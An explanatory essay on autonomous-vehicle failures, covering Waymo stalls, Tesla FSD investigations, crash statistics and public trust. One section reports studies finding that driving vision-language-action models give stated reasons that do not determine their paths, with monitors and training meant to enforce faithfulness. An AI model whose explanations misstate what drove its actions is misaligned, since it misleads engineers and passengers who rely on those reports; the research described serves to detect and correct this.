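| Situation | Go after stopping | Ask and wait | Pull over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
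| One dark signal, answer in 10 seconds | 91 | 5 | 60 | Ask |
| One dark signal, answer in 6 minutes | 91 | 180 | 60 | Pull over |
| Known power cut, answer in 10 seconds | 0.1 | 5 | 60 | Go |

If the software always assumes an answer within ten seconds, it makes the wrong choice in the second row, because it calculates a penalty of 5 for asking when the real figure is 180. The company knows how long its queue is and could send that information to the cars.

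Moving out of the lane can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and the driverless service never returned. Before a stopped car moves to the kerb, its software needs good evidence that nobody is underneath or close beside it.

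### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. This is probably the more important change, because it prevents requests instead of answering them faster. In the invented queue, halving the requests from 36 to 18 a minute would eliminate the backlog without adding agents.

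The change still depends on an accurate boundary. If the marked region includes streets that have power, cars there may too readily treat a light they can't read as dark. If it leaves out streets without power, cars there will keep requesting help. Power may also return to one street before the next, so someone has to keep the boundary up to date.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. These measures could help in emergencies that don't involve traffic lights.

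In its CPUC filing, Waymo argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. Its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully, and it had already identified improvements. San Francisco replied that regulators should prepare for larger fleets and worse disasters, such as an earthquake. The city has the stronger case, because even a small share of failures can cause serious disruption if they all happen in the same few hours. Fortune (2025) reports that the safety researcher Philip Koopman was concerned about the scale of the disruption for this reason, since driverless cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure.

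### What regulators changed

California began preparing its new rules in 2024, before the power cut, but several provisions address what went wrong. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and remote staff must be able to move the car as an official directs or let the official move it. A 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would clearly violate this rule.

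When an official sets an emergency zone, companies also have two minutes to notify their fleets. This deadline doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. On Grant Avenue, a prompt instruction might have kept other Waymos away but might not have freed one that was already stuck.

The rules don't set a minimum number of remote staff. The California DMV requires each company to describe how it decides how many must be available. That description could reveal poor planning, but a company could meet the requirement with a method based on ordinary days. Outsiders also don't know how much work the remote staff have, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

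Companies must now also report cars that become immobilised in a traffic lane, and say whether they blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or stalled within 50 metres of another of the company's cars. The definition covers cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Most of the 1,593 stops in December would probably not count, because the cars eventually drove on. The CPUC's two-minute measure includes these stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports of them as confidential. San Francisco has asked the commission to make the data public and to require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies.

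The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area or hours without suspending the whole permit. In a future power cut, this might reduce the number of stalled cars while leaving the service running elsewhere. However, a formal order may come too late if the emergency lasts only a few hours.

### More stalls in 2026

Waymos blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. The mayor then asked the state for standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its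 service in the city in November after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

Both events had other causes, so they don't test Waymo's fix for dark signals. But they suggest that fixing one cause of stalling is not enough. Waymo also needs a way to notice when many cars are stuck, whatever the reason, stop sending more into the area and get the stranded ones out.

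Stalled self-driving cars could become harder to move. According to *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's emergency crews have moved many of them by using the steering wheel and pedals. Crews would have to tow a vehicle built without those controls.

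## Driving learned end to end: Tesla at turn lanes, and models that explain themselves

Waymo's software produces explicit representations of lanes and objects, which engineers can use to trace some of its errors. A pure end-to-end model may not produce these. Tesla describes its recent driving software as end-to-end, and US regulators are investigating reports that its cars ran red lights, entered opposing lanes and went straight from turn-only lanes.

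### Two good paths with a bad average

The taxi at the half-hidden sign calculated an explicit 29% probability that the turn was the wrong way. An end-to-end network may also respond to uncertainty, for example by slowing down, but that uncertainty is spread across a huge number of internal values, none of which is labelled as the probability of a wrong-way turn.

Training can also teach a network that is unsure which way to go to predict a path no driver would choose. In an invented example, a car approaches a junction in a lane that allows drivers to go straight on or turn left. The lane for oncoming traffic is immediately to its left, and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. In the training recordings, half the drivers there went straight on and half turned left. The network has to predict where the car will be in three seconds, and its training penalty is the squared distance between that position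 and where the human driver actually was.

| Predicted position | Metres to the left | Metres ahead | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| Left turn | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Halfway between them | 4 | 20 | 32 |

The two real paths end 11.3 metres apart. A network that always predicts one of them is exactly right half the time and gets a penalty of 128 the other half, which averages 64. A network that predicts the halfway point is always 5.7 metres off, which gives a penalty of 32. Training therefore favours the halfway point, which is in the oncoming lane on the far side of the junction.

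Averaging causes the largest errors where the road is most ambiguous, and the error shrinks as the network's prediction becomes more certain. If 80% of the drivers went straight, the average would be 1.6 metres to the left, and the car would straddle the centre line. At 95%, the car would be 40 centimetres off-centre, which is harmless.

The network normally gets its direction from the route. But the direction can become unclear again if the instruction arrives late, or if the route goes straight on while the arrow painted in the car's lane points left.

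### Choosing one path and sticking to it

A network can avoid averaging by producing several complete paths and choosing one, or by picking a path at random in proportion to its estimated probability. Each path it chooses may then be sensible, but the choice can change.

Suppose the network draws a new path ten times a second, with a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning left. Consecutive draws differ 48% of the time, so the plan changes about four times a second. A car can't change direction that fast, so it would follow something close to the average of the two plans, 3.2 metres to the left, and still end up in the opposing lane. Always choosing the likelier path helps, but if the estimates hover around 50%, small changes in the image can still flip the choice.

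A simple remedy is to keep the current path unless another becomes much better. If the car changes its plan only when the alternative reaches 70%, a drift between 45% and 55% would have no effect. A car that starts with the wrong choice, though, will stick to it for longer. A contingency plan could instead slow the car while both options remain open, but only if the software represents them as separate branches.

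### The Austin video

Tesla began a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with about a dozen cars. According to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025), each had a human observer in the front seat. A passenger's video from the launch shows one car in a left-turn lane. The steering wheel turns back and forth, and the car goes straight. It then drives along a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and someone honks before it crosses the double yellow line to the correct side.

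Leaving the turn lane and entering the opposing lane may have been a single error. A left-turn lane often lines up with the left-turn lane for oncoming traffic across the junction, so a car that goes straight will enter that lane the wrong way unless it also moves right.

The wheel may have wobbled because the planner was switching between two paths, because the route changed as the car reached the junction, or because the software kept revising its estimate of where the lane continued. The video shows only what the car did, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

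Tesla could test possible causes of the wobble by replaying the car's recorded sensor data with one thing changed at a time. If the wobble disappeared when the route instruction stayed fixed, the route would be the likely cause. If it disappeared when engineers edited a clearer arrow into the images, the lane marking would be the likely cause. This is slower than reading a logged lane direction, but it works even when the network doesn't log one.

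NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) describes such contact as routine after reports of questionable driving and mentions another video that appeared to show a robotaxi speeding.

Tesla's software had shown this behaviour before. In February 2023, the company recalled cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, an earlier version of the driver assistance it sells to car owners. The recall summary, reproduced in NHTSA (2024), listed "traveling straight through an intersection while in a turn-only lane" among the faults. The robotaxis ran a related system, which Fortune (2025) calls an "unsupervised" version of FSD. But the software had changed a great deal since the recall, and the same behaviour could have had a different cause.

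### The federal investigation of supervised cars

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of traffic violations by Teslas with FSD switched on. It covers the "Supervised" and "Beta" versions, which require a human driver, but not the robotaxis. The agency estimated that 2,882,566 vehicles had this software.

NHTSA's (2025) opening summary lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes or fires. Ten incidents injured a total of 23 people, and nobody died. The table shows the main types of behaviour, and some reports appear in more than one row. The crash reports are those that companies must file with the agency.

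| Alleged behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped for a red light, or showing the wrong signal on the display | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Drivers reported that their cars crossed double yellow lines while going straight and tried to turn onto roads marked with wrong-way signs. PBS reports that many said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

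The complaints are allegations, and 58 reports from nearly three million vehicles aren't enough to calculate a rate, because many drivers never report a violation, especially if they brake in time, and some owners rarely use FSD. In a letter to Tesla on 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked for the number of miles driven each month with the system engaged, which would make it possible to calculate a rate. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and had added railway crossings to the investigation.

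### Red lights and the car's display

In at least some of the six red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. The stop suggests that the software had detected the red light. It may then have stopped detecting it, mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own, or read the light correctly and moved anyway. Each explanation would need a different fix, as was also true for the Waymos that stopped for school buses and then drove on.

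Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there. If the company corrected stored map data for that junction, its cars may still make the same mistake at similar junctions elsewhere. If it retrained the network on examples from Joppa, the improvement might carry over to those junctions, but Tesla would have to test its cars there to find out.

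The questions in NHTSA's December letter would help distinguish these causes. For each alleged crash, the agency asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and which lane the car planned to enter. NHTSA also asks how the system handles conflicts between its map and what it perceives.

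An end-to-end system can provide answers to some of these questions if it has extra outputs for lanes and signals, such as those used to draw the scene on the dashboard. But the car's planned path doesn't have to depend on these outputs. A car might correctly show a red light on its screen while another part of the network plans a path through the junction. A driver who sees that red light could reasonably, but wrongly, assume the car will wait. The letter's questions also cover such conflicts between what the system indicates to the driver and how it plans to respond.

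### Whether a driver could have stepped in

Tesla says FSD is a Level 2 system that needs a fully attentive driver at all times. NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, as in the 2018 Mountain View crash. Its investigation therefore focuses on whether FSD makes unexpected moves that leave drivers too little time to supervise.

Suppose a car stopped at a red light starts accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops the car after about 2.9 metres, probably before it reaches the crossing traffic. If the driver has relaxed because the car had already stopped, and takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car travels 8 metres, which may be far enough to reach the first crossing lane. Tesla can fairly say that an attentive driver would have prevented many such violations,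 but the system makes it harder to stay attentive when it stops normally and then starts again for no apparent reason.

For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla has an interest in the answer, so the recorded times of each warning and each movement of the wheel or pedals would be stronger evidence than the company's judgement.

### Delays and the present stage

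Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. According to an NHTSA memo (2026), the company called three large requests in short succession "unduly burdensome". Its search for complaints had also returned many unrelated records, and it still had to check 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February. Electrek (2026) reports a second extension, to 9 March, for crash data such as video. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and its software changes.

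PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation at the start of September 2026, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). At this stage the agency can close the case, upgrade it to an engineering analysis, or seek a recall. News reports sometimes confuse PE25012 with an older investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded the older investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal.

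### Tesla's driverless fleet

No one can argue that a driver should have intervened in the case of Tesla's robotaxis. According to Fortune (2026), the service had spread from Austin to five other cities in Texas and Florida by September 2026. Tesla was also adding the Cybercab, which has no manual controls that a passenger could use in an emergency.

In October, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA (2026) put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and counted four incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a defect investigation, which is not the same as opening a petition, as Lambert (2026) points out in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

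Evidence from the supervised cars is relevant to the robotaxis because the software is related, but it doesn't apply directly. Owners use FSD on almost any road, whereas Tesla planned to keep its first robotaxis away from difficult junctions. But human drivers correct some of the supervised cars' errors before they become violations, and those errors never reach a regulator. A low number of complaints about FSD would therefore be weak evidence that the same software could drive alone.

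### Models that put their reasons into words

Some developers have tried to make end-to-end models easier to inspect by having them describe the scene and give a reason for each action. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs text and a path for the car to follow.

Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA was an early example. Waymo built it on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and represented almost everything except the camera images as text, including the route instruction and the coordinates of the planned path. When the model described the important objects and its driving decision before writing the path, its planning improved by 6.7% in Waymo's tests. But EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation.

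In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), a language model writes a short reason for a decision, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. A separate network then produces the path through diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them in steps. NVIDIA trained the model on examples of such reasons, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the reasons and make them match the path more closely.

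In difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately than a version trained to produce only paths. Reinforcement learning improved agreement between its stated reasons and its actions by 37%. The model took 99 milliseconds to produce an answer in a car, so reasoning in words can now be fast enough for driving.

The improvement in planning doesn't show that the car acts on the words. Learning to write "the cones close the left lane" may teach a network to detect cones, which could improve the path even if it never depends on the sentence. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. Developers do this partly for speed. The survey warns that a faster model may keep the gains from training on written reasons while its reasons stop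 reflecting how it chooses a path.

### Scores from human raters

The usual accuracy score for these models is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. It works poorly in ambiguous situations. In the junction example, if the recorded driver went straight, a legal left turn ends 11.3 metres from the recording, while the path into oncoming traffic ends only 5.7 metres from it and so gets a better score.

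Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, addresses this with human judgement. It contains 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For selected moments, raters scored three candidate paths from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the score of the rated path it matches, or a lower score if it strays too far from all three. If raters gave 9 to both going straight and turning left, either would score well, but a path between them would lose points.

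Poutine, a fairly small vision-language model, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset with an average score of 7.99. An earlier version scored nearly as high as the recorded human drivers on a separate part of the data. Models can therefore produce paths that people approve of even in rare scenes, at least on average.

The score still misses some important failures. It covers one path from one recorded moment, so a model that switched between two highly rated paths every tenth of a second would score well each time, even though the car would waver. It also doesn't test what the model does after its own mistake, such as entering an opposing lane. And the raters judge only the path, so a model can score highly while giving a false reason for it.

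### Testing whether the reason caused the action

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the action. One way to test this is to replace the reason, keep the scene the same and see whether the path changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, by inserting reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration.

The paths stayed nearly identical whenever the model had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent movement. The inserted reasons had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5 in any configuration. They affected OpenREAD slightly, but only when it had no images. The paper concludes that the written reasoning is "functionally decorative" because the models produce it alongside the path and don't use it to choose the path.

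A more favourable interpretation is that a model may normally use its own reasons but ignore a planted one that contradicts the images. If the road ahead is clear and someone inserts an instruction to brake hard, ignoring it is the safe response.

That interpretation doesn't explain the results of *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). One of its tests used the models' own, unedited reasons. In scenes where a model's reasoning committed it to going left or right, the test checked which side the path from the same output reached. For two Alpamayo models, the stated direction gave almost no information about the direction of the path. It was much more informative for another model, AutoVLA.

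The measure is rough because it uses the sideways position of the end of the path, so a car that moves one lane to the left on a road that bends right may count as having gone right. A language model also labelled the stated directions and may have made mistakes. But AutoVLA did well on the same kind of test, so these problems probably don't account for the whole result.

The models' designs may explain the difference. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence, so each part of the path can draw on the words before it. Alpamayo passes its internal features to a separate path network, which may learn to rely on the images and the car's recent movement. NVIDIA's 37% improvement in agreement between words and path doesn't contradict the poor result, because a relative gain doesn't show how often they agreed to begin with. The two studies also measured agreement differently.

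When an engineer is investigating a wrong-way entry, a stated reason that isn't the real one can be worse than none. Suppose a car enters an opposing lane after generating the explanation "following the temporary lane marked by cones". The engineer should improve how the car interprets cones if that was the real reason, but doing so won't fix the fault if the path network was copying the car ahead. A passenger who reads the explanation on a screen can't tell whether it gives the real reason.

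### Checking the reason on the road

A car could compare its stated reason with its planned path before it moves. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies the difficulties of doing this while driving. Reasons usually refer to things in the scene, as in "stay behind the cyclist", whereas the path is a list of coordinates. To check its path against "stay in the turn lane", the car needs the lane's coordinates, which requires something like the explicit lane map that a pure end-to-end model leaves out.

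False alarms are another difficulty. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly flags one path in 1,000 would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If the car stopped each time, the monitor would become another cause of stalled taxis. A better response to a single alarm might be to slow down and plan again.

The monitor could also help to choose the path. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a method from robotics in which a robot arm samples several actions, simulates the outcome of each and carries out the one that best fits its written plan. In a car, this would make the written plan affect the action, but it would give no protection when the plan is wrong. If a model misreads a left-turn arrow as a straight one, it can write "continue straight" and then drive straight.

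Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a driving model equally for an accurate path, a faithful reason and the correct format. A separate trained critic, called Pinocchio, scores several elements of each reason, and the reward adds up the logarithms of those scores. One very low score reduces the total sharply, so a model can't easily make up for one false claim with several true ones. If the scores run from 0 to 1, for example, a reason scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets −2.5, whereas one scored 0.6 on all three elements gets −1.5, despite its slightly lower average.

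The model was trained on US data and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, so it is less likely to have memorised the answers. Gemini, a different AI model from the critic used in training, judged faithfulness in the test. A separate judge is useful because a model can learn to score well with its training critic without becoming more faithful. However, Gemini could still accept the same plausible but false reasons as the critic. Replacing the stated reason and checking whether the path changes would test the trained model more directly, particularly in scenes where the images are consistent with two paths and the reason could determine which one the model chooses.

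## How passengers and bystanders judge such behaviour

Passengers, police officers and other drivers don't know the probabilities behind a self-driving car's decisions, so they judge it by its movement, the signs they can see and what a human driver would do. In the earlier example, the taxi creeps forward at the half-hidden sign because that has the lowest expected loss, but the driver behind it sees a car that neither turns nor waits.

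### Why a calculated choice can look wrong

A choice that follows from the software's estimates can alarm people for at least four reasons, and one event may involve several of them.

People may notice a cue that the car missed. For example, a taxi passenger might read a whole sign through a side window while a lorry hides half of it from the car's camera. If the software relies too heavily on its map, it could calculate a risk of 0.4% and turn anyway. The passenger would be right to be alarmed, as was the Phoenix officer who saw a Waymo on the wrong side of the road.

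The car may detect something that people can't. For example, its lidar might pick up a cyclist beyond a parked van, and when the car brakes, the passenger sees no reason for it.

A self-driving car's movements may not show what it is about to do. People can mistake a pause to recheck a sign for a breakdown. In the 2025 video of a Tesla in Austin, the passenger could not tell from the turning steering wheel which way the car would go.

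Finally, the car may break a norm that human drivers share. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses to get out of the way, and few people at a bus stop would accept that as a reason to pass.

People may react in much the same way each time, but the remedies differ:

| Reason for alarm | Is the alarm justified? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The car missed a cue | Yes | Better perception and more accurate probabilities |
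| The car detected something hidden | No | An explanation, ideally before the car acts |
| The movement doesn't show the car's intention | It depends on what the car does next | A clearer path or an earlier signal |
| The car broke a shared norm | Often | A higher penalty for breaking the norm |

### Legible motion at a lane split

Roboticists call a movement legible if a watcher can infer its goal early. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, developed a way to plan such movements. Their score can be written as:

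legibility = Σ w(t) × P(true goal | movement up to time t) / Σ w(t)

P is the probability a watcher assigns to the true goal after seeing the movement so far. The weight w(t) falls over time, so a movement scores higher if the goal is clear early.

The method estimates P by assuming that watchers expect efficient movement. If a car's path would be a detour to the left branch of a road but not to the right one, a watcher will think the car is more likely to be heading for the right branch. Each unit of detour divides the odds of a goal by about 2.7, so a detour of two units makes the right branch about seven times as likely as the left.

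Suppose a taxi's lane splits in two ahead, and the taxi will take the right branch. The table shows the probability that the driver behind might assign to that choice during the last four seconds. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Taxi's movement | 4 s before | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavers left, then goes right | 50% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.51 |
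| Stays centred, then goes right | 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Drifts right early | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0.80 |

All three taxis end up in the same lane, but until the last second the driver behind the wavering one can do little better than guess which lane it will take.

Ordinary planners look for short, efficient paths. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people expect such a path if they already know the robot's goal, but those who don't may struggle to work out the goal in time. The paper cites earlier studies in which legible motion, which makes the robot's goal easier to infer, improved people's trust, comfort and sense of safety.

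In tests with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa found that moderately exaggerating a robot's movements made its goal clearer, but too much exaggeration confused people and made them less confident about the goal. A car can probably exaggerate less, because the extra drift could take it over a lane line. An indicator shows the same intention without moving the car.

Legible motion also requires the car to have a goal. A taxi that hasn't yet decided between the branches can't show which one it will take, and the first step of a contingency plan suits both. The clearest thing the taxi can do is slow down smoothly in the middle of its lane, which at least shows that it hasn't chosen yet.

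An outside display could show that the car is undecided. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), which compares ways for robots to show where they will move, cites a review of methods that include lights, displays, gaze cues and exaggerated paths. The paper points out that these methods often rely on people inferring a robot's future movement from its current path. That inference fails when a car is about to change its plan. Results from robots are only indirect evidence about cars, which move faster and give people less time to read a message. A display also can't correct a misread lane, so it would show the wrong turn.

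### Telling people what the car does and why

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested explanations on 64 university students in a driving simulator at Stanford. Each student drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

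Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who also heard why drove best, running off 1.06 times, but felt the most anxious and annoyed. Students who heard why the car was acting, whether or not they also heard what it was doing, rated it as more helpful and reliable.

These results are weaker than they look. Koo and colleagues measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only for running off the road. They also report a p-value below 0.001 for the pattern in the students' feelings, but their test statistic implies about 0.02. The driving results don't apply to taxi passengers, because the students were still steering.

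Researchers at the University of Michigan found that a self-driving car's explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before it acted. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told DBusiness that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". A self-driving taxi can easily announce that it is about to creep forward to read a sign, because it plans that step, but it may have no time to announce emergency braking.

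More trust is useful only if the car is reliable. In the Stanford experiment, the stated obstacle was always there, but the reason a driving model gives may have had no effect on its path. A confident explanation of a wrong turn could persuade a passenger to ignore a sign they had read correctly.

### Who people blame

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) ran five studies on how people divide blame between a human driver and an automated one. Participants read about an invented crash that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, one driver was in charge while the other monitored and could take over. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

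When only one driver made a mistake, participants in the first study gave that driver about 64 points more than the other. It made little difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine. When both made a mistake, they blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 17 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17 |
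| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and five | 4 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news article | 11 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic news article | 3 |

The difference was in the same direction each time, but it was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. Predicting a strong public reaction from the 17-point figure would therefore be risky.

People also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76 for blame, compared with 60 for a machine that drove while a human monitored it. If this carries over to real crashes, people will blame a driverless taxi more than a supervised Tesla for the same failure to brake. Awad and colleagues warn that juries could be too lenient with makers of cars that share control.

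In all five studies, participants responded to stories they knew were invented, in which somebody died, or would have died whatever the driver did. The results may not apply to a car that enters the wrong lane and harms nobody.

### Trust after an error

People can blame a human and a machine equally but still lose trust in the machine faster. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the blame paper, cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same error.

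Judging a whole fleet by one car's mistake can be reasonable when the cars share software and so tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Trust could also recover quickly if the company shows that a correction works across the fleet.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Companies often respond to public alarm by citing crash rates. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

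| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes in the same areas and gives more weight to the places where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

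The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it obtains the police report. Three more such crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable one.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows how Waymo compares with current traffic, but not with a careful, sober driver. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

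### Independent studies and criticism

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it counted 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

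The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. However, Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin sample covered only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is weak evidence.

IIHS judged which crashes were reportable partly from descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify such descriptions and checked the results against separate data fields in the same reports. Among crashes where the fields named a police agency, the model classed 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. For crashes with injuries, the equivalent figure was 7.5%. Studies that rely on the descriptions may therefore count too few driverless crashes. Waymo's injury and airbag figures come mainly from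 the data fields, so this problem affects them less.

Empty cars also make driverless cars look safer in the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but empty cars still affect the injury figures.

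The insurers' association NAMIC says its members still need credible data on claims, including their causes and repair costs, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Waymo does cite a study of 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

### Whether hesitant cars get hit more often

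Other drivers may worry that a hesitant car will cause a collision, and Jang's data partly support this worry. In crashes where two vehicles going the same way scraped sides, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. The driverless cars may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect it, or stopped in time to make the impact less severe.

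The evidence on rear-end crashes is more reassuring. According to *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS paper, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven vehicles, and Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Hesitation may still cause some rear-end crashes, but not enough to raise the rate above that of human-driven vehicles.

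### Whether a low crash rate answers the alarm

After IIHS published its study, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles. In the statement, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he warned against overreacting to "a single viral video".

Crash rates put an upper limit on the harm that the odd behaviour could have caused through collisions. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes of all kinds in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. That total would include any injury crashes caused by wrong-way entries on city streets.

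But a low total can hide a rare, dangerous fault, as with closed freeway lanes and school buses. Suppose Waymo's cars entered an oncoming lane once every million miles, and each entry had a 1% chance of causing an injury crash. That would be about 271 entries and three injury crashes. Preventing those crashes would improve Waymo's 82% reduction by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but a 1% chance of an injury crash would alarm anyone driving towards the car.

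Head-on crashes, the type most relevant to wrong-way driving, show the least clear improvement. Waymo counts nine in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected at the human rate. If its cars were no better than human drivers, chance alone would produce nine or fewer about 17% of the time. Other drivers may have caused some of the nine by crossing the centre line, so the count is also poor evidence that Waymo's cars cause such crashes.

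Many of the alarming events could not affect the comparison. It covers only surface streets, so it leaves out every entry into a closed freeway lane. It also counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo, so a crash doesn't count if a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a pole. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the method is fair, but it misses some of the harm a badly placed car can do.

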